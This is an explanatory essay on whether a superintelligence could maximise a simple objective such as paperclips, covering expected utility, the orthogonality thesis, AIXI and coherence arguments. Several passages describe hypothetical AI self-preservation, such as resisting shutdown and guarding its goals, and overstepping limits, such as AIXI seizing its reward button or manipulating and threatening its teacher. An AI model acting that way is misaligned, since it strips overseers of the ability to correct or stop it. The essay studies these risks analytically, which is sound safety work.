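# Could a superintelligence maximise a simple utility function?

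## Utility functions, simple objectives and superintelligence

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe rational choice, and AI safety researchers use them to describe what a very capable machine might pursue. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Could such a system direct everything it does towards one short, fixed objective, such as increasing the number of paperclips? The answer depends partly on what it means for a mind to have a utility function, which is less obvious than it sounds.

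### Utility and expected utility

The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities: EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o), where the sum runs over every possible outcome o of action A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose that being dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore takes the umbrella.

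If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes stay in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. Choosing under uncertainty therefore requires utilities that represent how far apart the outcomes are, as well as their order.

Preferences over lotteries can show how far apart options are in utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most. This person is offered Bangkok for certain or a lottery over the other two cities, and the odds are adjusted until they are indifferent. If they are indifferent when the lottery has a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the utility scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If Amsterdam is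 assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok gets 0.75; if they are assigned 1 and 5, Bangkok gets 4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but the ratios between the gaps are not.

This method assumes that people value a lottery at its expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern replaced the assumption with four conditions, or axioms, on the preferences themselves:

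- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into both of two options does not change which of them the agent prefers.

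Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the expected value of some utility function ranks every lottery as the agent does. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit. Writers on AI often call such preferences coherent, and call this and similar results coherence theorems. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not establish whether any given person or machine satisfies the axioms, and it does not restrict what the agent likes.

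Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, but contemporary decision theorists mostly use it as a measure of preference. A machine whose utility is the number of paperclips therefore need not enjoy paperclips or anything else.

### The paperclip maximiser

The standard example of a simple objective comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) uses it twice, to make different points. Bostrom first held it "perfectly possible" to have a superintelligence whose sole goal is entirely arbitrary, such as manufacturing as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to alter that goal. In the second passage, the goal arises by accident when a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting machine turns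 first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The paperclips, which nobody in the story wants, stand for any short objective that takes no account of human welfare.

The origin of the paperclip maximizer idea is a little uncertain. *Paperclip Maximizer*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety research, at one time traced it to conversations between Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky around 2003, and later to a mention by Yudkowsky on a mailing list. Yudkowsky has since described the intended lesson differently from the way most readers took it. In his account, people give the machine some goal other than making paperclips, and its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to humans. So a machine could acquire a simple objective either from its designers' instructions or from a training process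 with results they did not foresee.

The goal "as many paperclips as possible" does not fully specify a utility function. Suppose a machine must choose between 100 paperclips for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of 300 and a 50% chance of none. If utility is the number of paperclips, the gamble has an expected utility of 150, against 100 for the certain option, so the machine gambles. If utility is the square root of that number, the gamble has an expected utility of 8.66, against 10 for the certain option, so the machine takes the 100. Both machines always prefer more paperclips to fewer, so they make identical choices when outcomes are certain. They differ in how much risk they accept. The first machine takes the gamble whenever the chance of 300 is above one in three, while the second requires a chance above about 58%.

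With a square-root utility function, each additional paperclip is worth less than the one before. The first hundred add 10 units of utility, and the next two hundred add only 7.32. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that people value money this way, which is why a poor person and a rich person can reasonably disagree about what the same lottery ticket is worth.

The phrase "paperclip maximiser" also leaves timing unspecified. The count might cover the paperclips that exist at some date or all those ever made, and later ones might matter less than early ones. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), a paper on the mathematics of idealised agents, is typical in pairing its utility function with a separate discount function that sets the weight of the future, and a designer has to supply both. An agent that discounts steeply would take a hundred paperclips today over three hundred next year. Filling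 in such details takes only a few more symbols, so the finished objective is still simple. But the phrase covers a whole family of agents, some of them much more willing to gamble than others.

### Having a utility function and fitting one

An explicit maximiser is an agent that represents a utility function internally and chooses actions by computing which one scores highest. Bostrom had this kind of machine in mind in 2003 when he described a "definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal". He contrasted it with humans, whose competing drives and ideals may not include a top goal, and recommended the explicit design to anyone building a superintelligence.

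An as-if maximiser is an agent whose choices an observer can describe as maximising some utility function, whatever happens inside it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows only that an agent whose preferences meet its axioms is a maximiser in this weaker sense. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) accordingly says that such preferences behave "as if" they were maximising an expected utility. Several critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy object that an agent may be representable by a utility function without having one, because the same agent also fits other descriptions, including some on which its degrees of belief break the laws of probability and it fails to maximise expected utility. Something besides the agent's choices must therefore determine which description is true.

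An example from Levine shows the difference, although Levine uses it for another purpose. An ordinary thermostat acts as if it preferred a certain room temperature. Suppose an electrician connects it to an air conditioner instead of the heater. Each fall in temperature now triggers more cooling, so the room keeps getting colder. The as-if description was accurate only until the wiring changed. An explicit maximiser with the same preference and a correct model of the new wiring would have left the air conditioner off.

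If a superintelligence is an explicit maximiser, its objective is a part of the machine, which engineers might in principle locate and read. If it is an as-if maximiser, its utility function may be only an observer's summary of its behaviour. A complicated enough function can fit any behaviour, so the existence of such a summary is weak evidence until one knows how short it is.

Explicit maximisers also have a practical limit, because any that people build will have to approximate. Perfect maximisation needs exact probabilities and a search through exponentially many possible futures, which, as Levine notes, assumes unlimited computing power. The purest explicit maximiser in the literature is AIXI, a mathematical ideal by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and takes the action with the highest expected value, but no computer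 could run it.

### Inputs, world states and histories

The axioms don't define what counts as an outcome. This matters a great deal for a paperclip maximiser, because its utility function could assign numbers to at least three different things.

One option is to define the utility function over the agent's own sensory input. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) uses a utility function of this type, which takes the agent's complete sequence of perceptions and returns a number. The usual version of AIXI is close to this, since the environment sends a reward signal with each observation and the agent maximises the sum of the rewards. A paperclip maximiser of this kind would count the paperclips in its camera image, so it would value a screen in front of the camera showing a full warehouse as much as a real full warehouse.

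A utility function can instead be defined over states of the world, so that it counts actual paperclips. The agent then gains nothing from a screen showing paperclips it knows are fake. Because it never observes the state of the world directly, it needs a model of the world that includes paperclips and a way to estimate how many there are. This is the paperclip maximiser most people picture, and it is harder to specify than the version that runs on camera images.

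The broadest domain for a utility function is the whole history, including the agent's own actions. Levine defines utility over complete trajectories, which list every hidden state of the world, every observation and every action. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly extends AIXI from summed rewards to utilities over entire histories of interaction, including infinite ones. Such a function can assign different utilities to two futures that end with the same number of paperclips because the agent lied in one of them. A preference for making paperclips without deceiving anyone is therefore easier to express over histories than over final states.

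Endless histories raise another difficulty, because even a well-defined utility function may then have no policy that maximises it. The same paper gives the example of an agent that must take a certain action at some time, but for which taking it one step later is always slightly better. No policy is best, because for every date on which the agent might act, there is a better one. The paper avoids this problem by requiring the utility function to satisfy a form of continuity.

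### Superintelligence and its goals

In 2003 Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most gifted humans at nearly everything, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good at only one thing. Corporations and the scientific community do not qualify either. They can do things that no individual could, but they are worse than single humans in many fields and too loosely integrated to count as intellects.

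In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind define superintelligence more strictly, as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They suggest that, at a minimum, it should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain. Genewein and colleagues also allow one superintelligence to consist of millions of instances running in parallel. This complicates talk of its utility function, because the instances might not share an objective.

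Both definitions concern ability and do not specify what the system is trying to do. The same is true of the best-known formal approach, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) sums up as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A high score means that an agent would do well at many different goals, but does not show which goal it has. There is dispute over whether great ability nonetheless limits which goals an agent can have. The best-known claim that it does not is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

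A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps achieve another goal. The paperclip maximiser's final goal is to make paperclips, and its instrumental goals include obtaining steel, electricity and money and understanding metallurgy. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue similar instrumental ones. Everitt and colleagues list the usual candidates, which are improving oneself, preserving oneself and one's goals, and acquiring resources. A simple final goal therefore does not imply simple behaviour. A machine whose only final goal was to make paperclips might have reason to learn chemistry, negotiate contracts and study the people who could switch it off.

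Developers train today's leading models instead of programming their behaviour line by line. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. Further training then shapes what it does, partly by scoring its actions with a numerical reward. Nobody writes a utility function into such a model, and Levine points out that the reward often does not become the objective that the trained model pursues.

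### Five separate questions

People who disagree about paperclip maximisers are often answering different questions. One is whether a superintelligence with a simple objective is possible. A single coherent design would show that it is, even if the design were odd and unlikely to be built. Another is whether such an agent is inevitable, which is a much stronger claim. It would require an argument that intelligence itself pushes every agent to become a maximiser, and a further argument that the function it maximises must be short. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not provide the second argument.

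How likely such an agent is depends on how people build AI systems and what their training methods tend to produce. It is also unclear whether anyone can state a short objective that keeps its meaning for a mind that understands the world much better than its designers did. People in an office know what "paperclip" means, but a system that models the world as fields and particles would have to decide which arrangements of them count as paperclips. Even if someone wrote the objective down and installed it, the machine might keep it, or it might alter or discard it on reflection.

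## What the orthogonality thesis says about simple goals

Orthogonal axes meet at right angles, so a point can move along one without moving along the other. In 2012, Bostrom described possible minds as points on a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. He claimed that nearly every point represents an agent that could logically exist. A very intelligent machine could therefore have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of calculating the digits of pi forever. This is a claim about which minds are possible, not how likely they are.

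Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Some philosophers use "rationality" in a richer sense, in which certain basic preferences are irrational however well an agent pursues them. Bostrom takes no side on whether they are right, but an agent that is irrational in this sense could still be a superb planner. If intelligence were defined to require sensible goals, the paperclip maximiser would not be called intelligent, but Yudkowsky points out in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, that the machine could still do just as much.

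Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated set of motivations, or the processing power to connect them to its decisions. A mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The limits on memory and processing restrict complicated goals in weak minds, so they leave simple goals possible at every level of intelligence. Wanting to be stupid shows that a simple goal can conflict with staying intelligent, but the paperclip goal is not about the agent's own intelligence.

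In the same paper Bostrom wrote that an AI with a goal like counting sand or making paperclips would be easier to create than one with human-like values. The thesis does not entail this. The natural argument for it is that a count takes a few lines to define, whereas nobody has managed to write down everything that humans value. That argument is more persuasive when a designer programs the goal by hand than when a system learns from an enormous body of human writing, because such training might produce human-like dispositions more readily than a goal of making paperclips. Someone could accept the orthogonality thesis and still think a paperclip maximiser would be among the harder superintelligences to build.

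### Weak and strong forms

Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. In the weak form, an agent that optimises for making paperclips is possible because the goal is tractable. In the strong form, this agent need not be complicated, inefficient or unable to think clearly about itself. The only difficulty in its thinking is finding a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that leads to a great many paperclips.

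The weak form of the thesis could be true even if the strong form is false. Suppose a mind could pursue paperclips wholeheartedly only if some defect kept it from noticing how pointless they were. Such a mind is possible, so the weak form would be true, but the strong form would be false. The defect might also keep the mind from ever becoming superintelligent.

Both forms apply only to tractable goals, and a goal can be short without being tractable. One of Yudkowsky's examples is the goal of making the SHA-512 value of the quantum state of the universe equal zero as often as possible. SHA-512 is a standard function that scrambles any data into a string of 512 bits, and nobody would know how to start pursuing this goal. Another example is making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which is impossible. Yudkowsky also excludes goals that dictate how the agent must think, such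 as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

The strong form of the thesis could be refuted. An agent has to find actions that produce paperclips, but it may also have to work out how to ensure that it, or any successor it builds, keeps pursuing them. Yudkowsky accepts that it would count against the thesis if this second task turned out to be unusually hard for every goal except kindness to all sentient life. It would be cheating to avoid this problem by counting the second task as part of the "difficulty of the goal".

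One argument for the weak form relies only on the number of possible minds. If a million bits are enough to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and the claim that at least one of them wants paperclips has that many chances to be true. Yudkowsky concedes that this argument is very generic, since it works just as well for any other property a mind might have. It may weaken the assumption that an AI must resemble a person, but it doesn't show how goals and intelligence are related.

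### The aliens who pay for paperclips

Yudkowsky begins his argument for the strong form by imagining that aliens come to Earth and credibly promise a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip people make. People would then want to know how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and how to find a policy that produces a very large number. Neither question poses any special intellectual difficulty. People would also keep harvesting and eating food, because they could see that starving workers make few paperclips.

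The answers to these questions are facts that do not depend on why anyone asks. Without the aliens, an agent could ask the same questions and simply act on the answers. It would face the same calculation as the people working for money, and would need no further ability to carry it out. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent whose final goal is paperclips could make them at least as well as humans, or superintelligent humans, would if paid enough.

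The humans in the story want money, but they are also curious about things with no obvious bearing on paperclips, and such curiosity sometimes proves useful in ways nobody foresaw. A machine that cared only about paperclips might therefore neglect a subject like electromagnetism. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who thinks so has found a better policy for making paperclips, which is to do some basic research first, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find it too.

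This reply works for an agent that can estimate the value of open-ended research at least as well as people can. It is weaker for an agent with limited computing power, for which a built-in taste for exploring might work better than any estimate it could make. But a designer could presumably build that taste into how the agent searches for plans without changing its final goal.

### A planner that accepts any objective

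A more direct argument is to write down an agent and see where its goal goes in. Suppose the agent has a model that supplies P(o | π), the probability of outcome o if it follows policy π. Choose any utility function U. The agent calculates the expected utility of every policy and adopts the best one:

π* = arg max_π Σ P(o | π) × U(o)

Here "arg max" means the policy with the largest sum. Suppose the model predicts that building a factory has an 80% chance of yielding 1,000 paperclips and otherwise yields nothing, while planting an orchard will certainly yield 50 trees and, from leftover wire, 10 paperclips. If U is the number of paperclips, the factory scores 800 and the orchard 10. If U is the number of trees, the factory scores 0 and the orchard 50. The agent makes the same predictions and follows the same procedure in both cases, but it chooses differently because U has changed.

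Yudkowsky points out that agents like this are counterexamples to any argument that every possible mind must end up valuing some particular thing. However, they need unlimited computing power. The simplest ones also cannot modify themselves, so self-reflection might still somehow narrow the choice of goal. Yudkowsky reports that by early 2017 researchers had specified agents that do reason about themselves and keep their preferences stable. These agents could also be given any utility function, but the computing time they needed was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they considered, so no practical machine could run them.

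A critic could still argue that every practical superintelligence will be benevolent. That would be true only if the shortcuts that make planning feasible existed for "which policies protect all sapient life?" but not for "which policies lead to the most paperclips?" Yudkowsky knows of no reason to expect this difference. It would be odd, because both calculations draw on much the same knowledge of physics, engineering and people.

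### AIXI and its inputs

The planner above takes its model of the world for granted. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, includes a way of learning one. Yudkowsky (2015) compares it to the perfect rolling sphere of elementary physics, which is unrealistic but a necessary first step towards understanding anything more complicated. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the whole agent in one line, which in slightly shortened notation is:

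aₖ = arg max_aₖ Σ_oₖrₖ … max_aₘ Σ_oₘrₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

AIXI exists for m cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward rₖ. If the task is chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a computer program that represents one complete hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions. The last sum includes every program that, given the agent's actions, would output exactly the observations and rewards in question. Each program has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so each additional bit halves the weight, and a program ten bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of the weight. AIXI learns by discarding programs that contradict what it has already seen.

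The bracket contains the total reward from now until the end. The alternating sums and maximums work like the search in a chess program. The agent averages over what the environment might do next, assumes it will then choose its own best action, and repeats this through cycle m.

Genewein and colleagues explain that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though another agent may do better in a single environment. A computer can only approach AIXI's choices through a calculation that never ends. Practical approximations are far weaker, but Hutter describes one that learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Because the same program learned all the games, it is a small working example of one learning method pursuing different objectives.

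But the formula has a term for rewards, which are part of AIXI's input, and none for paperclips. AIXI's owners could try pressing a reward button whenever it makes a paperclip. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, AIXI would then use its intelligence to gain control of the button, since that yields more reward than doing what the owners want. Hutter thought a robot controlled by AIXI would probably not hack its own reward system, because it would then die early and get little reward in the long run, but he listed manipulating or threatening its teacher as a possibility. On either account, AIXI would make paperclips only while that was the best way to get reward.

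*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* replaces the reward with a utility function over histories, but this does not fully solve the problem. AIXI's history contains only its own actions and perceptions, so a screen showing a full warehouse would still score as highly as an actual full warehouse.

A true paperclip maximiser also has to find paperclips inside its model of the world. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, which may contain nothing that corresponds to a paperclip. Yudkowsky makes the same point with diamonds, and says it would not be easy to rework a computable relative of AIXI to care about creating them. This does not refute the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that some design can have the goal. The alien story gives some reason to think that a suitable design other than AIXI exists, since humans can plan to make real paperclips and would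 not confuse them with pictures of paperclips.

### Armstrong's defence

Armstrong defends the thesis at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". If an agent's goal is to prove a statement that depends on how intelligent the agent is, its intelligence cannot vary while the goal stays fixed. An agent also could not function if it needed five planets' worth of material to store its goal, or twenty years to check what the goal was. Armstrong therefore defends a restricted version of the thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. The goal of making paperclips easily meets both conditions.

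Armstrong's first piece of evidence was AIXI. An online draft of *General purpose intelligence* described AIXI as the best possible maximiser of any utility function it is given. A commenter objected that AIXI can maximise only a sensory reward channel, and Armstrong thanked them for the correction. The published paper refers to reward signals instead, and covers any goal that someone can measure and pair with such a signal. A footnote sets aside the problem of connecting the measurement to the thing in the world it is meant to track, which is a large part of the difficulty for a paperclip maximiser.

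To get from ideal agents to physically possible ones, Armstrong imagines asking an AIXI-like super-agent to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue some goal G. If it succeeds, the design is an intelligent real-world agent with goal G, even though its designer could never exist. This does not prove that the super-agent would succeed, but it makes denial harder to defend. Someone who thinks no efficient agent could have goal G must also think that no training method or evolutionary pressure could produce one, and that a human society would fail to build one even with a million years, vast resources and a strong incentive. Armstrong finds it hardest to believe that such a society, itself a kind of agent, could not pursue G effectively if it badly wanted to.

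Many designs that people might build, including neural networks, have no separate utility function to swap out, so the planner's formula does not cover them. For these designs, Armstrong offers constructions that add a goal from outside. Someone with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task without becoming less intelligent. A programmer could build a similar arrangement into one machine, in which a simple component measures progress towards G and punishes a capable component for falling short.

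Armstrong's argument for superintelligence uses an oracle, a system that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to, then choose the one that best serves G. If oracles are possible, the combined system is a superintelligence with goal G, although the human-level AI still has to think of options worth asking about. A committee of human-level AIs might also supervise a superintelligence on behalf of G. Armstrong admits that this would fail if the superintelligence could trick any committee, so the committee argument supports the thesis only for moderately superhuman systems.

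### How strong a rival the defence defeats

Armstrong distinguishes two ways in which the thesis could be wrong about superintelligences designed by humans. "Incompleteness" is the claim that there are large categories of goals that none of them could have. "Convergence" is the stronger claim that all of them would have one of a small set of goals. Armstrong argues mainly against convergence. For it to be true, even designers who foresaw it and did everything they could to prevent it would have to fail. A builder with immoral aims, for instance, would try hard to make a machine that was indifferent to morality. Armstrong thinks convergence is very unlikely, but acknowledges that the same argument is weaker against incompleteness.

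Convergence is easy to argue against because it is a claim about all superintelligences. Suppose that 99 out of every 100 superintelligences that people might realistically build would be friendly, because their developers want them to be and the available methods mostly work. The exceptions would make convergence false and the orthogonality thesis true, but superintelligence and friendliness would still be strongly related in practice. The relationship could equally run the other way, if the easiest methods of building a very capable mind tended to give it inhuman goals. Armstrong's arguments are compatible with both cases. The word "orthogonal" can mislead readers here, because statisticians often use it to mean "uncorrelated", which is a much stronger claim than the one Armstrong defends.

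Armstrong's practical conclusion is that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so designers have to work at instilling the goals they want. The arguments support this warning, but not an estimate of how often designers will fail.

Incompleteness is harder to dismiss, and one version of it concerns simple objectives. Yudkowsky reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a significant chance, though below 50%, that only some tractable utility functions can remain stable in powerful but limited systems that reflect on themselves. Such a system might be able to adequately supervise only direct functions of sense data while retraining itself. If so, a superintelligence could stably maximise the number of paperclips its camera shows, but not the number in the world. Yudkowsky considers this possibility bad news because most human-friendly goals would also be unstable.

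### Which goals are probable, and which can be installed

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence does not imply human morality. It disputes that we should expect a reflective, self-improving intelligence to keep a thin goal that emerged in training. This is compatible with even the strong form of the thesis as Yudkowsky defines it, which concerns how much harder it is to design a mind for one goal than for another, given a deep understanding of how minds work. Training and competition could heavily favour some goals even if a designer with that understanding could build a mind for any of them with equal ease.

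Armstrong expected in his draft that the thesis would matter less as AI research progressed. While nobody knows how people will build superintelligence, the range of goals it might have is very wide. Once the methods and the builders are known, he argued, the likely outcomes narrow to the goals the designers intended and a few specific ways of getting them wrong. Evidence about actual training methods should then replace the thesis as a guide to a machine's goals.

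Whether a superintelligence could have a particular goal is a separate question from whether people could give it that goal. Bostrom noted in 2012 that people might know how to build the intelligent part of a machine and still find it hard to give it a goal of their choice, whether arbitrary or respectful of human interests. This is as true of making paperclips as of promoting human welfare. Armstrong adds that designers may install exactly the goal they wrote down and discover only later that it was not the one they wanted, a risk familiar to programmers.

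## Whether intelligence forces an agent to maximise expected utility

The orthogonality thesis allows a superintelligence to have almost any goal, but it does not imply that a superintelligence must maximise something. A separate argument is that it must, because an agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes give up things it wants and get nothing in return, and a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice this and stop. Every superintelligence would then behave like a maximiser, however it started out. If this is right, all very capable minds share the paperclip maximiser's general form and differ from it only in what they maximise.

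### Preferences that go round in a circle

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), he claimed that self-improving systems converge on a single architecture, which comes from von Neumann's work on economics. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), he argued that such systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions, and that almost all of them will then protect those functions from modification. *AGI-08 Talk* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009) gives the example of a chess program whose owners also want it to play checkers. The program has to weigh a game of chess against a game of checkers, and a utility function can record how much each is worth.

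The money pump is the standard illustration of what goes wrong without a utility function. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, each time strongly enough to pay 1 coin for the swap. It starts with A and 30 coins. A trader offers it B in exchange for A and a coin, then C for B and a coin, then A for C and a coin. The agent accepts all three offers, which leaves it with A again but only 27 coins, and after ten such rounds it has no coins left.

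No utility function can represent the preferences of an agent that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. It would need U(B) > U(A), U(C) > U(B) and U(A) > U(C), which together imply U(A) > U(A). An agent that ranked C first, B second and A third might pay 2 coins to get from A to C, but it would refuse to swap C for A.

Decision theorists call the circling agent's strategy dominated, because another available strategy would leave it better off in some way it cares about and worse off in none. Here the better strategy is to keep A and all 30 coins. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes the point with pizza toppings, and repeats an example of Omohundro's that needs no trader. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. Any of the six possible rankings of the cities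 would end the taxi rides, so the argument doesn't settle which city the person should prefer.

Yudkowsky extends the argument from the order of an agent's preferences to their strength. In his example, a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. The administrator pays $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that saves one child, but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. Cancelling the transplant and buying the machine would save two more lives and leave $900,000 to spend. If no such rearrangement can save more lives, the administrator's choices must be consistent with a single price per life, apart from complications with items too large for the budget. The administrator need not have a price in mind, and might be horrified by the idea. So Yudkowsky concludes that the agent acts as if it were maximising a utility function,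 whereas Omohundro expected machines to represent their utility functions explicitly.

The last step of the argument connects avoiding waste to superintelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so even a very powerful machine might waste resources somewhere by going in circles. But it would still look coherent to people who weren't clever enough to notice.

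### A robot that only twitches

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepts that a superintelligence would look coherent to us but denies that this tells us much about it. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Let h be the history so far and a the agent's next action. Then define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

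The agent scores 1 at every step by acting as it already does. Consider a robot that always twitches, and suppose it can either twitch or keep still at each of three steps. Twitching three times scores 3, and each of the other seven possible sequences scores 2 or less, so the robot maximises U. The same construction works for an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A", or one that follows a long list of randomly generated actions.

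Even the victim of a money pump can be described as having coherent preferences. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. This person might value a banana most at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. If so, their preferences are not circular, and they paid three pennies for exactly what they wanted. Nobody can show that an agent is incoherent from its behaviour without assuming something about which features of the world it cares about.

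The phrase "its utility function" is misleading when applied to the twitching robot, because more than one utility function fits the robot's behaviour and knowing one would not help to predict it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, points out that one could equally describe the robot as wanting the exact course of events that is unfolding, or as indifferent between all outcomes. Nobody can write out Shah's function without already knowing what the robot does in every situation, which leaves nothing to predict. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not help, because it needs the agent's preferences between all possible lotteries, and an observer sees only the choices the agent actually makes.

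A machine that just twitches is very different from a machine that has the goal of twitching as much as possible, although each maximises a utility function. The machine with the goal has a simple objective much like the paperclip maximiser's, and it would have reason to secure a supply of electricity and stop people from switching it off. The two might behave identically until someone reached for the switch, when the machine without the goal would go on twitching.

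Shah argues that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, because it could contain an excellent model of the world and know how to bring about many different outcomes without that knowledge affecting its actions. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot. But this is a fact about what people want from machines, and the original argument was supposed to rely only on intelligence.

### Which utility functions tell us something

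Ronny Fernandez (2019) thinks Shah's argument is sound but misses a connection between maximising utility and having goals. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed when the best way to predict it is to treat it as a maximiser. The best way could be the quickest, or the one used by the shortest computer program that predicts the system.

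Two programs could predict the twitching robot. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the movement that scores highest on a function that rewards whatever the robot's twitches cause. The second program is much longer and no more accurate, so the robot is not goal-directed. A chess program, by contrast, is easier to predict if we assume it has a goal. Calculating its next move by hand from the source code would take a very long time, while asking which move would help it win gives a reasonable guess in seconds.

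This proposal gives some meaning to the phrase "its utility function" by excluding functions that merely restate the agent's behaviour. But the result depends on who is predicting the behaviour. Shah answered that many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptop wants something, yet they need not fear that it will take over the world. Another commenter noted that the definition does little to help assess a proposed AI design, since one would have to work out how the system behaves before knowing whether the maximiser description is the efficient one. Fernandez also expects most systems more intelligent than us to be best described as maximisers, but leaves the argument for later.

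Another way to exclude trivial cases is to limit what the utility function can be about. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) considers an agent that acts over several steps, in a world without chance, where only the final state has any value. Suppose a warehouse can contain 0, 100 or 300 paperclips, and the agent can move between any two of these states in one step but always stays in the current one. For this policy to be optimal, 0 paperclips must be at least as good as 300, because the agent stays at 0 when it could move to 300. By the same reasoning, 300 must be at least as good as 0, and likewise for every other pair, so all three states must be equally good. The agent therefore cannot be maximising paperclips, minimising them or pursuing any other preference about the final state.

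So "everything maximises something" is false if only the final state can have value, but true if the steps along the way can too, because one can always reward each step the agent takes. The post concludes that coherence is a nontrivial condition for agents that steer towards distant results. A commenter objected that this starts from a utility function over outcomes, whereas coherence theorems usually start from preferences and have to derive one. The commenter also asked why a superintelligence should come from this restricted set of agents, which the theorem does not address.

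### Pressure towards coherence

Grace disputes Shah's conclusion. Shah showed that coherence does not logically rule out any behaviour, but Grace argues that it could still make some behaviour much more likely. Grace also argues that whether an agent is coherent depends on its internal preferences and beliefs, as well as on what it does. If those preferences conflict, the agent has a reason to change, even when an observer could construct a utility function that fits everything it has done.

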